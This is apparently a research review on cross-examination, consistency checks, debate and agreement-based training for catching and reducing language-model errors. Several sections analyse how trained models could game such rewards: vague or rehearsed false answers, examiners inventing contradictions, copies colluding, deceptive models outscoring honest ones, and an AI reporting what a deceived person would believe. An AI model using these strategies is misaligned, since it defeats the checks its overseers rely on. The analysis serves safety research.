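An examination contained six or seven questions on average. The researchers read 96 of them, half with correct verdicts and half with wrong ones, and found several strategies:

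- *Restating the claim as a question*, in about 60% of the examinations. After the claim that the first *Fast and Furious* film came out in 2001, the examiner asked in which year it was released.
- *Rephrasing an earlier question*, in about half.
- *Checking what the claim implies.* If Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, he should be known for directing films. GPT-3.5-turbo did this in 87.5% of its correct detections and GPT-3 in 70%.
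- *Breaking the claim into steps.* To test whether Edmund is the second-oldest child in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, the examiner asked for the birth order, the ages, and who comes second. This appeared in about 75% of GPT-3.5-turbo's examinations but only 10% of GPT-3's, which may help explain why GPT-3.5-turbo was usually the better examiner.
- *Asking for evidence*, in about 30%.

Asking for evidence is a weak test, because the examinee can invent it. In one examination, GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When asked which club he joined that year, it answered Sporting CP, the club he had just left. Asked for proof, it wrote that Sporting had released official documents confirming the transfer. The examiner then rejected the original claim, although the error was in the later answer that contradicted it. The examinee had given at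 least one wrong answer in about 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim.

### False answers that support one another

When the examinee's claim was true, it gave wrong answers during questioning in only about 14% of cases. When the claim was false, it did so in about half of the cases the examiner caught and about 80% of those the examiner missed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in the missed cases the examinee may have held many false beliefs that fit together. If so, these are consistent errors, which the model repeats and supports whatever the examiner asks.

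The 80% is a rough figure because the sample contains only 48 wrong verdicts, some of which were rejections of true claims. A published transcript also suggests that the falsehoods an examiner accepts aren't always consistent with each other. GPT-3.5-turbo claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). Under questioning, it repeated this and said that an octahedron has eight faces and 12 edges, with three edges meeting at each vertex. Some of these numbers are consistent, since eight vertices with three edges each make 24 edge-ends, or 12 edges. But in any solid of this kind, vertices minus edges plus faces must equal 2, and the examiner missed that these answers give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4.

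The examinee may also have given wrong answers it didn't believe, making them up to fit its original claim, which it could see while answering. To test this, researchers could ask the same questions in separate conversations without showing the claim. If the model had made up its answers, they should often change, whereas a model with a settled false belief should repeat its mistakes.

### Contradictions and the examiner's own knowledge

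An examiner can reject a false claim because the examinee's answers conflict, or because the claim contradicts facts the examiner learned in training. The experiment does not separate these two causes. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 77.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and LLaMA-7B 48.4%, so the examiner could often have judged LLaMA's claims without asking any questions. A model examining itself lacks this advantage, but it could still recognise a false claim on rereading it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is needed to establish whether the examiner uses the examination in its verdict.

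Some rejections may have come from neither source. When GPT-3.5-turbo examined itself, 14.8% of examinations ended without a clear verdict, and these count as rejections. The reported precision and recall imply that it rejected about a third of all claims in single runs, so nearly half of its rejections may have come from examinations that reached no clear verdict.

An experiment to separate the two sources would have the same examiner judge the same claims with different information:

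| What the examiner receives | What it can use |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | Its own knowledge |
| The claim and the questions, without answers | Its own knowledge, plus any help from thinking of questions |
| The full transcript, with every name replaced by an invented one | Mainly contradictions |
| The full transcript | Both |

If the examiner did as well with the claim alone as with the full transcript, the questioning would add nothing. The researchers could also edit the answers about true claims so that one contradicts the claim. An examiner that relies on contradictions should then reject more of those claims, while one that relies on its own knowledge should not. Detecting contradictions can't be separated completely from using knowledge, since recognising a contradiction often requires knowing, for example, that Hymenaeus isn't another name for Hera, or how the vertices and faces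 of a solid are related.

Later methods come closer to testing only for contradictions. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that extracts simple statements from a model's explanation of its answer. The system then writes yes-or-no questions, along with the answers the model would give if it were consistent with its explanation. The final step only compares the model's answers with the expected ones, so it doesn't need to know which are true. A mismatch shows that the model contradicted its explanation, but the original answer may still be correct.

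*InterrogateLLM* (2024) has a model reconstruct the question from an answer several times, on the assumption that an invented answer will produce a different question. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) uses indirect questions to detect made-up references, but acknowledges that looking a reference up in a publication index would be more accurate. *PICon* (2026) questions chatbots that play a person with an invented life story. If the character claims to have a job, the questioner eventually asks for the company, the manager's name and the route to work. PICon checks the answers for contradictions and, separately, for details that don't exist in the real world.

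Other results suggest that the checking model's knowledge matters a lot. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, trained probes on a model's activations to recognise its wrong answers. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a wrong answer a higher error score than a right one, where 0.5 is guessing. For errors that Llama 3.1 8B repeated every time on science questions, adding a probe on a second model that read the same answers, without any questioning, raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on larger models detected errors in other models' text better, and that all probes did better on text from smaller models.

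A model checking a different model's output can raise many false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewed AI-written outputs for errors. Only 771 of the 2,759 problems reported by reviewers from other models were real (28%), compared with 374 of 1,480 for same-model reviewers (25%).

### What newer models change

Cohen and colleagues tested models that are long outdated, and the later studies discussed here don't repeat their experiment, so its scores are not estimates for current models. Newer work shows two changes that affect questioning in opposite ways.

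Questioning a model can itself create contradictions, which an examiner could mistake for signs of a false claim. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers repeatedly told models "You are wrong" after mathematics questions. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 19.1% at its lowest point, and repeating "Are you sure?" lowered it from 31.6% to 26.8%. Many newer models are less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that eight of nine reasoning models held their answers significantly better than GPT-4o, though the differences were small. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest accuracy before the challenges. Steadier models should cause fewer false alarms, as long as they don't stick to wrong answers just as firmly.

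Repeated errors also make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes as models get larger. Tan and colleagues had models answer each question once with their most likely response and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer of the other errors than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

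Such errors defeat methods that only repeat the question. The best known is semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Five answers that agree give 0, and a split of three to two gives 0.67. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the measure's AUROC was 0.88 on errors that varied but 0.46 on self-consistent ones. It fails on the self-consistent errors almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected them because the answers agreed. But the other detectors they tried, which don't compare samples, also did worse on these errors.

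Cross-examination might still catch some of these errors, since a model can repeat a false answer every time but contradict it when asked about something related. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a promising case in which Llama 3.1 8B often failed questions that combine facts about scientists, even when it could supply each fact separately. On questions where it knew both facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52. SelfCheckGPT, which compares each sentence of a response with other sampled responses (*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2025), reached 0.59, and a checker that could read the scientists' full profiles reached 0.93. The study didn't test cross-examination, but separate questions about the two facts should bring out the answers that conflict with the mistake.

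Resampling also did poorly for GPT-5.2, with an AUROC of about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.60 on Natural Questions in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025). The AUROCs for two much smaller models were even lower, so this doesn't show that newer models are harder to check.

### Cost compared with asking again

The averages that Cohen and colleagues report for GPT-3.5-turbo imply roughly 14 model calls per examination if the examinee answers questions one at a time, or 10 if it answers each batch together. A majority vote over three examinations takes about 30 to 40 calls, and the prompts get longer as the transcript grows. Resampling typically needs five or ten short answers to the same question, plus a way to group them by meaning.

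Cohen and colleagues didn't use resampling as a baseline, so we can't tell from their results whether cross-examination is worth the extra computation. This is a serious gap because their examiners restated the claim as a question in about 60% of cases, and doing that is close to resampling.

Some tasks may not need even resampling. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7–8 billion parameters on PopQA and TriviaQA. In most cases, confidence at the first token of a single answer predicted correctness better than agreement among ten samples, and in the rest it did about as well as the best method. Cohen's confidence baseline, which multiplied the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, scored an F1 of only 53–65 for GPT-3. A better confidence measure might have narrowed the gap with cross-examination.

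Using a second model can also be cheap if it answers only once. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), one check by a model from another family scored 0.819 at detecting errors, while semantic entropy with five samples scored 0.824, which is within the margin of error. The check cost $0.14 per 1,000 items instead of $0.35. Adding an answer to a differently worded prompt raised the score to 0.852, higher than ten-sample semantic entropy at 29% of its cost. Neither check includes questions about related facts, so a fair test of cross-examination would have to measure whether its additional questions catch errors that these cheaper checks miss.

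## Using cross-examination to train models

Cohen and colleagues trained neither the examiner nor the examinee. They suggest training the examiner to ask better questions, but a developer could also reward both players according to how each examination turns out. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes explains that a single debate between two copies of a model gives no particular reason to believe the winner. The hope is that a model trained to win debates for long enough ends up giving correct answers. But players adapt to whatever earns the reward, so a model may learn to hide mistakes that the same questions would have exposed before training.

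### Turning contradictions into a reward

In a simple version of the game, the examinee makes a claim, the examiner asks questions about it, and a checker compares the claim with the answers. Let $C$ be 1 if the checker finds a contradiction and 0 if it doesn't. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{examinee}}=-C,\qquad r_{\text{examiner}}=C$$

Suppose the examinee claims that a novelist published her first book in 1950. The examiner asks when she was born and how old she was when the book came out, and the examinee answers 1930 and 25. That would put the book in 1955 or 1956, so the examinee loses a point and the examiner gains one, without anyone having to look up the novelist.

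Cross-examination should encourage honesty because true answers fit together without planning, while a false claim needs supporting answers to every question the examiner might think of. This only helps if the examinee knows the truth. The examinee can also resolve a contradiction by changing a true answer. If the novelist was really born in 1925, correcting the birth year resolves the conflict, but changing the book's date to 1955 also resolves it and earns the same reward.

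### What the players could learn instead

The easiest way for the examinee to avoid contradictions is to be vague. "She began publishing around the middle of the century" fits any of the dates above. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the same evasiveness in debates they ran between people, with human judges. Their remedy was a fixed format in which each side lists explicit claims and the opponent objects to particular ones. A developer could similarly demand a year, a probability, or a yes or no. But some questions have no honest short answer, and for those the format forces the examinee to sound more precise than it should.

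The examinee can also say "I don't know" to everything. Penalizing each refusal discourages this but encourages bluffing. If the penalty is 0.2 for a refusal and 1 for a contradiction, the examinee does best to answer whenever its chance of being caught in a contradiction is below 20%. It would then tell a well-prepared false story that has a 5% chance of failing, and withhold a true but complicated account in which it has a 30% chance of slipping up.

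Training also lets the examinee rehearse. Over thousands of rounds, it can learn which questions tend to follow a claim and settle on answers that fit. Separate conversations expose answers that a model improvises, but not a story that training has stored in its weights. New examiners with unfamiliar questions would make rehearsal harder, but developers would have to train them. Developers could also mix in questions with known answers, so that a false story eventually contradicts a known fact. That requires some of the known answers the method was meant to do without, and it doesn't help with stories unrelated to the known facts.

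The examiner has bad strategies available too, because it earns a point for any contradiction, including one that it caused. It could exploit the ambiguity of "first book", which might mean a privately printed pamphlet or the first novel from a publisher. Or it could keep asking "Are you sure?", which makes some models abandon correct answers. One remedy is to have another model judge whether each contradiction is genuine and to penalize the examiner for those that aren't. With a reward of 1 for a genuine contradiction and a penalty of 3 for a spurious one, the examiner should report only those it expects the judge to uphold at least 75% of the time. This protects the examinee but discourages the examiner from reporting subtle, real contradictions, and the outcome depends on a judge that can be wrong.

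If both players are copies of one model, they may end up cooperating. Under the original rule, an examiner forgoes points by asking easy questions. But suppose the developer adds penalties for refusals and spurious contradictions, and trains a single set of weights on the sum of the two rewards. Each contradiction then adds 1 to the examiner's reward and subtracts 1 from the examinee's, so only the penalties affect the total. The model does best by asking itself easy questions and answering them plainly. The developer can remove this incentive by crediting each reward only to the role that earned it, or by training a separate examiner, which takes more computation. Neither remedy ensures that the examiner recognises false beliefs it shares with the examinee, and even models from different developers may share such beliefs because they learn from much of the same text.

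### Letting an adversary choose the checks

Paleka and colleagues propose a narrower version for forecasting. They worry that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on the consistency measure without forecasting better. They suggest adding an adversary that picks the checks it predicts the forecaster will fail, but they have not trained such a pair.

The training signal would be contradiction, which a program could calculate as the arbitrage score. The forecaster also has to give a number, so it can't be vague or refuse to answer. A forecaster that always answers 50% fails only three kinds of check. A randomly chosen kind would catch it 30% of the time, but an adversary would soon learn to use those three. On the "but" check, the three 50% forecasts have an arbitrage score of 0.17, far above the failure threshold of 0.01. The corresponding repair changes them to 67% for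 "P or Q" and 33% for each of the two ways it can happen. The repaired forecasts are consistent, but they reflect no more knowledge of the events than the original ones.

An adversary would also select faulty checks, such as a supposed paraphrase that changes "deaths" to "casualties". If 2% of the question sets produce large violations because they are faulty, and another 2% produce equally large ones by exposing real contradictions, half of what a successful adversary finds will be false alarms. Random selection would pick a faulty set only 2% of the time. Paleka and colleagues also suggest sampling checks at random, to include more kinds of check in training with little extra computation.

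### Answering for earlier statements in a debate

Cross-examination also has a specific meaning in research on debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other in short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that verdict is the training signal. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes an OpenAI team's work in the second half of 2019 on how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. The team's cross-examination rule deals with ambiguous statements.

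Suppose a debater argues that a company made a profit of more than $10 million because it earned $12 million from its shops and had other costs of $1 million. If "earned" refers to sales, the statement about the shops is true but doesn't establish a profit. If it refers to what was left after the shops' costs, the conclusion follows but the statement is false. Because these debates pursue only one disputed point at a time, the debater can say it meant sales if the opponent challenges the $12 million, or profit if the opponent challenges the conclusion.

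Under the cross-examination rule, the organisers save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant and quote the reply to the judge. The copy doesn't know which point the debate went on to pursue, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If the copy says it meant "sales", the opponent attacks the conclusion, and if it says "profit", the opponent attacks the figure. If the copy's replies conflict with what the debater says later, the opponent can show the judge the conflict as evidence, but the judge still decides the reward.

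In theory, the rule lets a judge settle much harder questions. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. According to Barnes and Christiano, cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes questions whose shortest proof may be too long for anyone to read. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

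A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real debaters without contradicting itself. In a simplified example from Barnes and Christiano, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors. Mathematicians know it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. Questioning a saved copy doesn't help, because the copy can't locate the error either.

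Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But in their debates between people, they could construct arguments with hidden errors for every physics question they studied, and they couldn't see how to tell these arguments apart from honest ones of similar length. They report no solution. These experiments show how people can exploit the rules, but they didn't train a model on cross-examination.

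### A model that sets its own questions

The trained systems closest to these proposals use other signals. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, had a single model invent problems and solve them, with nothing to start from but a prompt naming the topic. For arithmetic and algebra the signal is agreement. The model attempts each problem $N$ times, and an attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. If $m$ attempts match, the reward for setting the problem is

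$$r_{\text{setter}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 1<m<N\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

(The paper's general formula has 0 in place of 1, but according to its description of the experiments, a problem counts as too hard when no two attempts agree.) With $N=4$, the setter earns its reward when two or three attempts agree.

Like the examiner in the two-player game, the setter is rewarded for finding questions on which the answers conflict. It gets no reward for a question so confusing that every answer is different, which discourages some trick questions. It also gets no reward when all four answers agree, even if they are all wrong, so the reward does not encourage it to look for consistent errors.

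For programming, the setter writes five tests along with each problem, and a solution's reward is the fraction it passes. Nobody checks that the tests are right, so the reward measures agreement between two outputs of the same model. The table gives accuracy in percent for 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
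|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward only for a correctly formatted answer | 82.6 | 55.3 | – |
| Solver trained, setter fixed | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Solver and setter trained | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

Chen and colleagues describe these as genuine gains in reasoning. The claim is convincing for multiplication, but on linear equations, rewarding format alone produced about 11 of the 16 points gained. Training the setter added 1 to 5 points, which is weak evidence for training an examiner, since scores varied between runs and the programming test has only 123 problems. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because they are each run's best test score during training.

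In one published example, the model set itself the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, rounded 3.69 down to 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.7. If most attempts drop the fraction, training rewards the mistake, a risk that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also considered having the setter supply the solution, but rejected this for arithmetic because two roles with the same weights are equally prone to error.

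### Debates scored by a judge

In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic reported that models in its earlier attempts at debate training failed to engage with their opponents. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They had two copies of Llama-3-8B read a short story and defend rival answers to a question about it. Each debater gave an opening speech and one reply. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted.

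The training signal was the judge's expected confidence in a debater's side at the end of the debate. For each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches, continued the debate from each to the end, and trained the model to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence. The reward didn't depend on which side was correct, though the researchers used the answer key to pair every correct answer with a tempting wrong one.

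The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the model before this stage of training. The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent. That model became more persuasive too, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. Training with an opponent nearly doubled the number of words the debaters quoted from the story, which gave the judge more evidence.

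However, debate kept most of its benefit when the debaters couldn't challenge each other. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when it read two speeches written independently. One-turn debates, which leave no chance to reply, produced equally accurate verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation had little effect on the judge in their experiments. Their debaters weren't allowed to question each other, so the results don't show whether Barnes and Christiano's rule would help.

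### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction comes from research on how to pay people for honest reports when nobody can verify them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer $A_t$ is before and after reading another's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ earns

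$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr(A_t)$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the reward is log 3, or 1.10. If reading it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the reward is −0.69. The signal is a loose form of agreement in which the answers don't need to match, since somebody who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Wen and colleagues similarly searched for labels that predict one another, but they used a single model for all the predictions.

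Qiu and colleagues damaged Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then scored answers to questions on subjects from mathematics to law, and trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the Llama model. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama, so it seems to restore honest answers rather than add knowledge.

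A weak expert can work well because it can't solve the problem alone and has to rely on what it reads. If an expert already gives the other answer a 90% probability, even a perfect explanation can score at most log(1/0.9), or 0.11. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Direct judgment by a 7-billion-parameter model reached a correlation of 0.24, so peer prediction is most useful when no judge of comparable ability is available.

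A theorem about the method shows that if all the participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is each one's best policy as long as the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Another equilibrium may give the same reward, though. For example, if every model swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert expected this, their answers would predict one another just as well.

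The theorem also doesn't cover models that deceive together. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or three of the four models gave them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two models were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. This resembles a rehearsed story in cross-examination, except that several models tell it. A varied pool of models makes a shared story less likely, but someone has to assemble the pool and have grounds to believe that most of the models in it are honest.

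Results also vary widely between subjects. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' prior beliefs differ less in the sciences.

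## When agreement is evidence of truth and when it is not

The case for consistency training is an argument with three premises:

1. True answers fit together.
2. False answers tend to conflict, either with true answers or with one another.
3. Removing a conflict usually removes a false answer.

If all three hold, a model trained to be consistent will also become more accurate.

The first premise follows from logic for any sound constraint, but only when all the answers being compared are true. A true answer can fail a check if the model gets the related question wrong. For example, GPT-3 correctly gave the year Ronaldo joined Manchester United, but its examiner rejected the claim because GPT-3 made a mistake later.

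The second premise depends on how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and we ask it twice. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten alternatives, both attempts are right in 36% of cases and agree on a wrong answer in 1.6%, so two matching answers are right with probability 0.96. If it always makes the same mistake, the attempts agree on a wrong answer in 16% of cases, and that probability falls to 0.69.

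The third premise fails whenever training changes the true answer to match the false one. If exactly one of two conflicting answers is right and the method chooses at random which to keep, the model becomes consistent but, on average, no more accurate. Accuracy improves only if the method keeps the right answer more than half the time.

### How much a passed check should raise confidence

Let $a$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $s$ the chance that a right answer passes a check, and $f$ the chance that a wrong one does. By Bayes' rule,

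$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{a\,s}{a\,s+(1-a)\,f}$$

Suppose 70% of answers are right, right answers pass 95% of the time, and wrong ones pass 30% of the time. An answer that passes is then right with probability 0.665/(0.665 + 0.09) = 0.88.

Suppose the developer then trains the model to pass this check, and the model learns to make its wrong answers pass 90% of the time. The probability that a passing answer is right falls to 0.665/(0.665 + 0.27) = 0.71. The model is still right 70% of the time overall, so passing the check is now almost no evidence that an answer is right. Failing the check is also much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. Before training, only 14% of the answers that failed were right, and afterwards 54% are.

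The developer might have hoped instead that every wrong answer that used to fail would become right. The table compares the two outcomes per 1,000 answers.

| | Right and pass | Wrong and pass | All that pass | Passing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 665 | 90 | 755 | 88% |
| Wrong answers learn to pass | 665 | 270 | 935 | 71% |
| Failing wrong answers become right | 865 | 90 | 955 | 91% |

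Without ground truth, the developer can see only the total that pass. This total rises from 755 to 935 in the first case, where accuracy stays at 70%, and to 955 in the second, where accuracy rises to 91%. A large fall in contradictions is therefore weak evidence that training worked if the training rewarded that fall.

The usefulness of the check depends on the ratio $s/f$, which drops from 3.2 to 1.06 when the model being trained learns to produce wrong answers that pass. At a ratio of 1, the check is uninformative. Measuring $f$ requires knowing which answers are wrong, so *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) suggests using tasks that have an answer key, such as mathematics, and hiding the key from the checking model. This gives an estimate of $f$ for mathematics, but $f$ may be higher on questions that nobody can mark.

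A developer can also train on some kinds of check and keep others for testing. This exposes a model that has learned a trick specific to the training checks, but not a model whose false answers are all consistent with each other.

### False answers that fit together

It is easy to construct a set of false answers that passes every consistency check. Suppose a model places every event in a novelist's life five years too late. Her age at each event, the order of her books and the gaps between them are all still correct. Only a question that connects her life to something outside it, such as a war she lived through, can reveal the mistake, and if the model shifts the war too, the answers remain consistent. Unlike a forecaster that passes many checks by always giving an uninformative 50%, this model gives specific answers and passes all of them.

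A more worrying case is a model that reports what a human would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to get a model to tell us what it knows. In their main example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows it. The AI may be able to predict this, and people want to train it to answer questions honestly. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer themselves, and on those cases two policies give identical answers:

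- Report what the AI's own model of the vault implies.
- Work out what a person watching the screen would believe, and report that.

The policies differ once somebody has tampered with the camera. The second policy says that the diamond is still there, that nobody has entered the vault and that the camera is working properly. A deceived person would give the same answers, and they are consistent because that person has a coherent picture of an undisturbed vault. Cross-examination wouldn't help either, since the policy can work out what that person would say to each new question.

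Training on human labels may even favour the policy that predicts human beliefs over the honest one, because if people mislabel some of the training cases, only the first policy matches those labels. Consistency constraints push slightly the other way, because real people contradict themselves and a model that copied them exactly would fail some checks. But the model could pass by reporting what a careful person would believe after noticing the contradictions, and that person would still not know about the camera. Farquhar and colleagues' objection to contrast-consistent search is another version of this problem, since what experts believe satisfies the same rules as what is true.

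Christiano and his co-authors present this as a possibility that a reliable training method would have to rule out, and they did not measure how often it happens. Most of the evidence on whether agreement leads to truth in practice comes from a simpler constraint, that a model should give the same answer each time it attempts a question.

### Rewarding the commonest answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses this constraint as a reinforcement learning reward. The model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the most common final answer serves as the pseudo-label, as it did for the solver that Chen and colleagues trained.

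Suppose that of 16 solutions, nine give the same wrong answer, five give the right one, and two give something else. The average reward is 9/16, or 0.56. Each solution with the common wrong answer scores 0.44 above the average, and each correct solution scores 0.56 below it. Training favours solutions with above-average rewards, so the update pushes the model away from the right answer.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this. The table shows how often the majority is right when a question has only two possible answers.

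| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

*Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound for the case where the right answer is more probable than any other by a margin $\Delta$. With $K$ possible answers, the chance that a vote among $G$ samples fails is at most $(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes sampling error, which more samples reduce, from the error that arises when the model's most probable answer is wrong, which need not shrink with more data. According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), training on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most probable answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

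### Gains on mathematics and science

Despite this, training on agreement often works. Prasad and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on problems where at least four of eight solutions gave the same answer, and gave more weight to problems where the most common answer won by a wide margin. After two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) had risen from 41.2% to 63.9%, compared with 64.3% for similar training with correct answers. On MATH (competition problems), it rose from 14.5% to 19.7%, compared with 20.3%. The filter mattered a lot on MATH, where only about 600 of the 6,700 training problems passed it in the first round. Some of the improvement may come from learning to lay out an answer, which accounted for much of Chen and colleagues' gain on linear equations.

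Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, used agreement to choose a solution to give to a teacher model. Their method samples 32 solutions and picks one that reaches the most common answer. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, is given that solution and assigns a probability to each possible next token throughout all 32 solutions. The model trains to match those probabilities without being given the chosen solution. On 83 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 66.0% to 76.5%, compared with 70.3% for a majority-vote reward and 76.9% for a teacher given a correct solution.

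The difference between agreement and truth was larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training with the most common answer raised accuracy from 43.9% to 54.6%, while training with correct solutions raised it to 62.5%. One likely reason is that the original model's majority answer was right on only 62% of the GPQA questions, compared with 83% of the competition problems.

The team also divided 1,493 combinations of model and question according to the state of the vote before training.

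| Commonest answer | Cases | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with at least half the votes | 875 | +4.3 |
| Right, with fewer | 239 | +21.5 |
| Wrong, with fewer than half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 |

These counts directly test the second premise. The answer was right in 875 of 916 cases (96%) when at least half of the samples agreed, and in 41% of cases when fewer did. Agreement was therefore strong evidence of truth for these models on these questions. The method did harm only in the rare cases where the model was confidently wrong.

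There is less evidence from outside mathematics and science. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge the quality of other models' replies, using pseudo-labels and the agreement between several critiques in place of human ratings. The method beat ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning by an average of 1.5% across five benchmarks and four base models.

### Why wrong labels can do little harm

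Accuracy rose slightly on the 338 questions with a weak wrong majority. This is surprising if training pushes a model towards its most common answer even when that answer is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step adds up the updates from many questions and applies the total to one set of weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether they push the weights in a shared direction.

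Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have wrong labels. Let $s_g$ be the typical size of the update that a question would contribute with its correct label, and $s_e$ the typical size of the sideways error that a wrong label adds. Let $\rho_g$ and $\rho_e$ measure how well the correct updates and the errors line up across questions, with 0 for no shared direction. The total sideways error, relative to the total correct update, is $R$, where

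$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, all updates are the same size, and $\rho_g=0.02$, which is close to what the team measured in one model. With a batch of 256 questions, $R$ is 0.22 if the errors have no shared direction and 0.35 if they line up as well as the correct updates do. With 10,000 questions, $R$ falls to 0.04 in the first case, because unrelated errors cancel out, but only to 0.30 in the second.

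On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the errors from majority voting were no more aligned than those from random rewards. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the team estimates that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Deliberately reversing up to 30% of accurate labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share by a common rule, which marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, destroyed it.

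This is good evidence about mathematics, where calculation errors are usually independent of each other. It doesn't carry over to questions on which a model has a systematic misconception, where Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail. They also expect failure when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. Even in their experiments, the model trained on correct answers ended with a more accurate majority vote than the model trained on self-generated labels.

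### How training on agreement collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on others. Peak accuracy was roughly double the starting accuracy for all three training sets, and for two of them it matched the accuracy from training with correct answers. The choice of model may partly explain these gains. Gkountouras and colleagues point out that, in earlier research, even random rewards could greatly improve the mathematics scores of Qwen models but mostly failed on other models.

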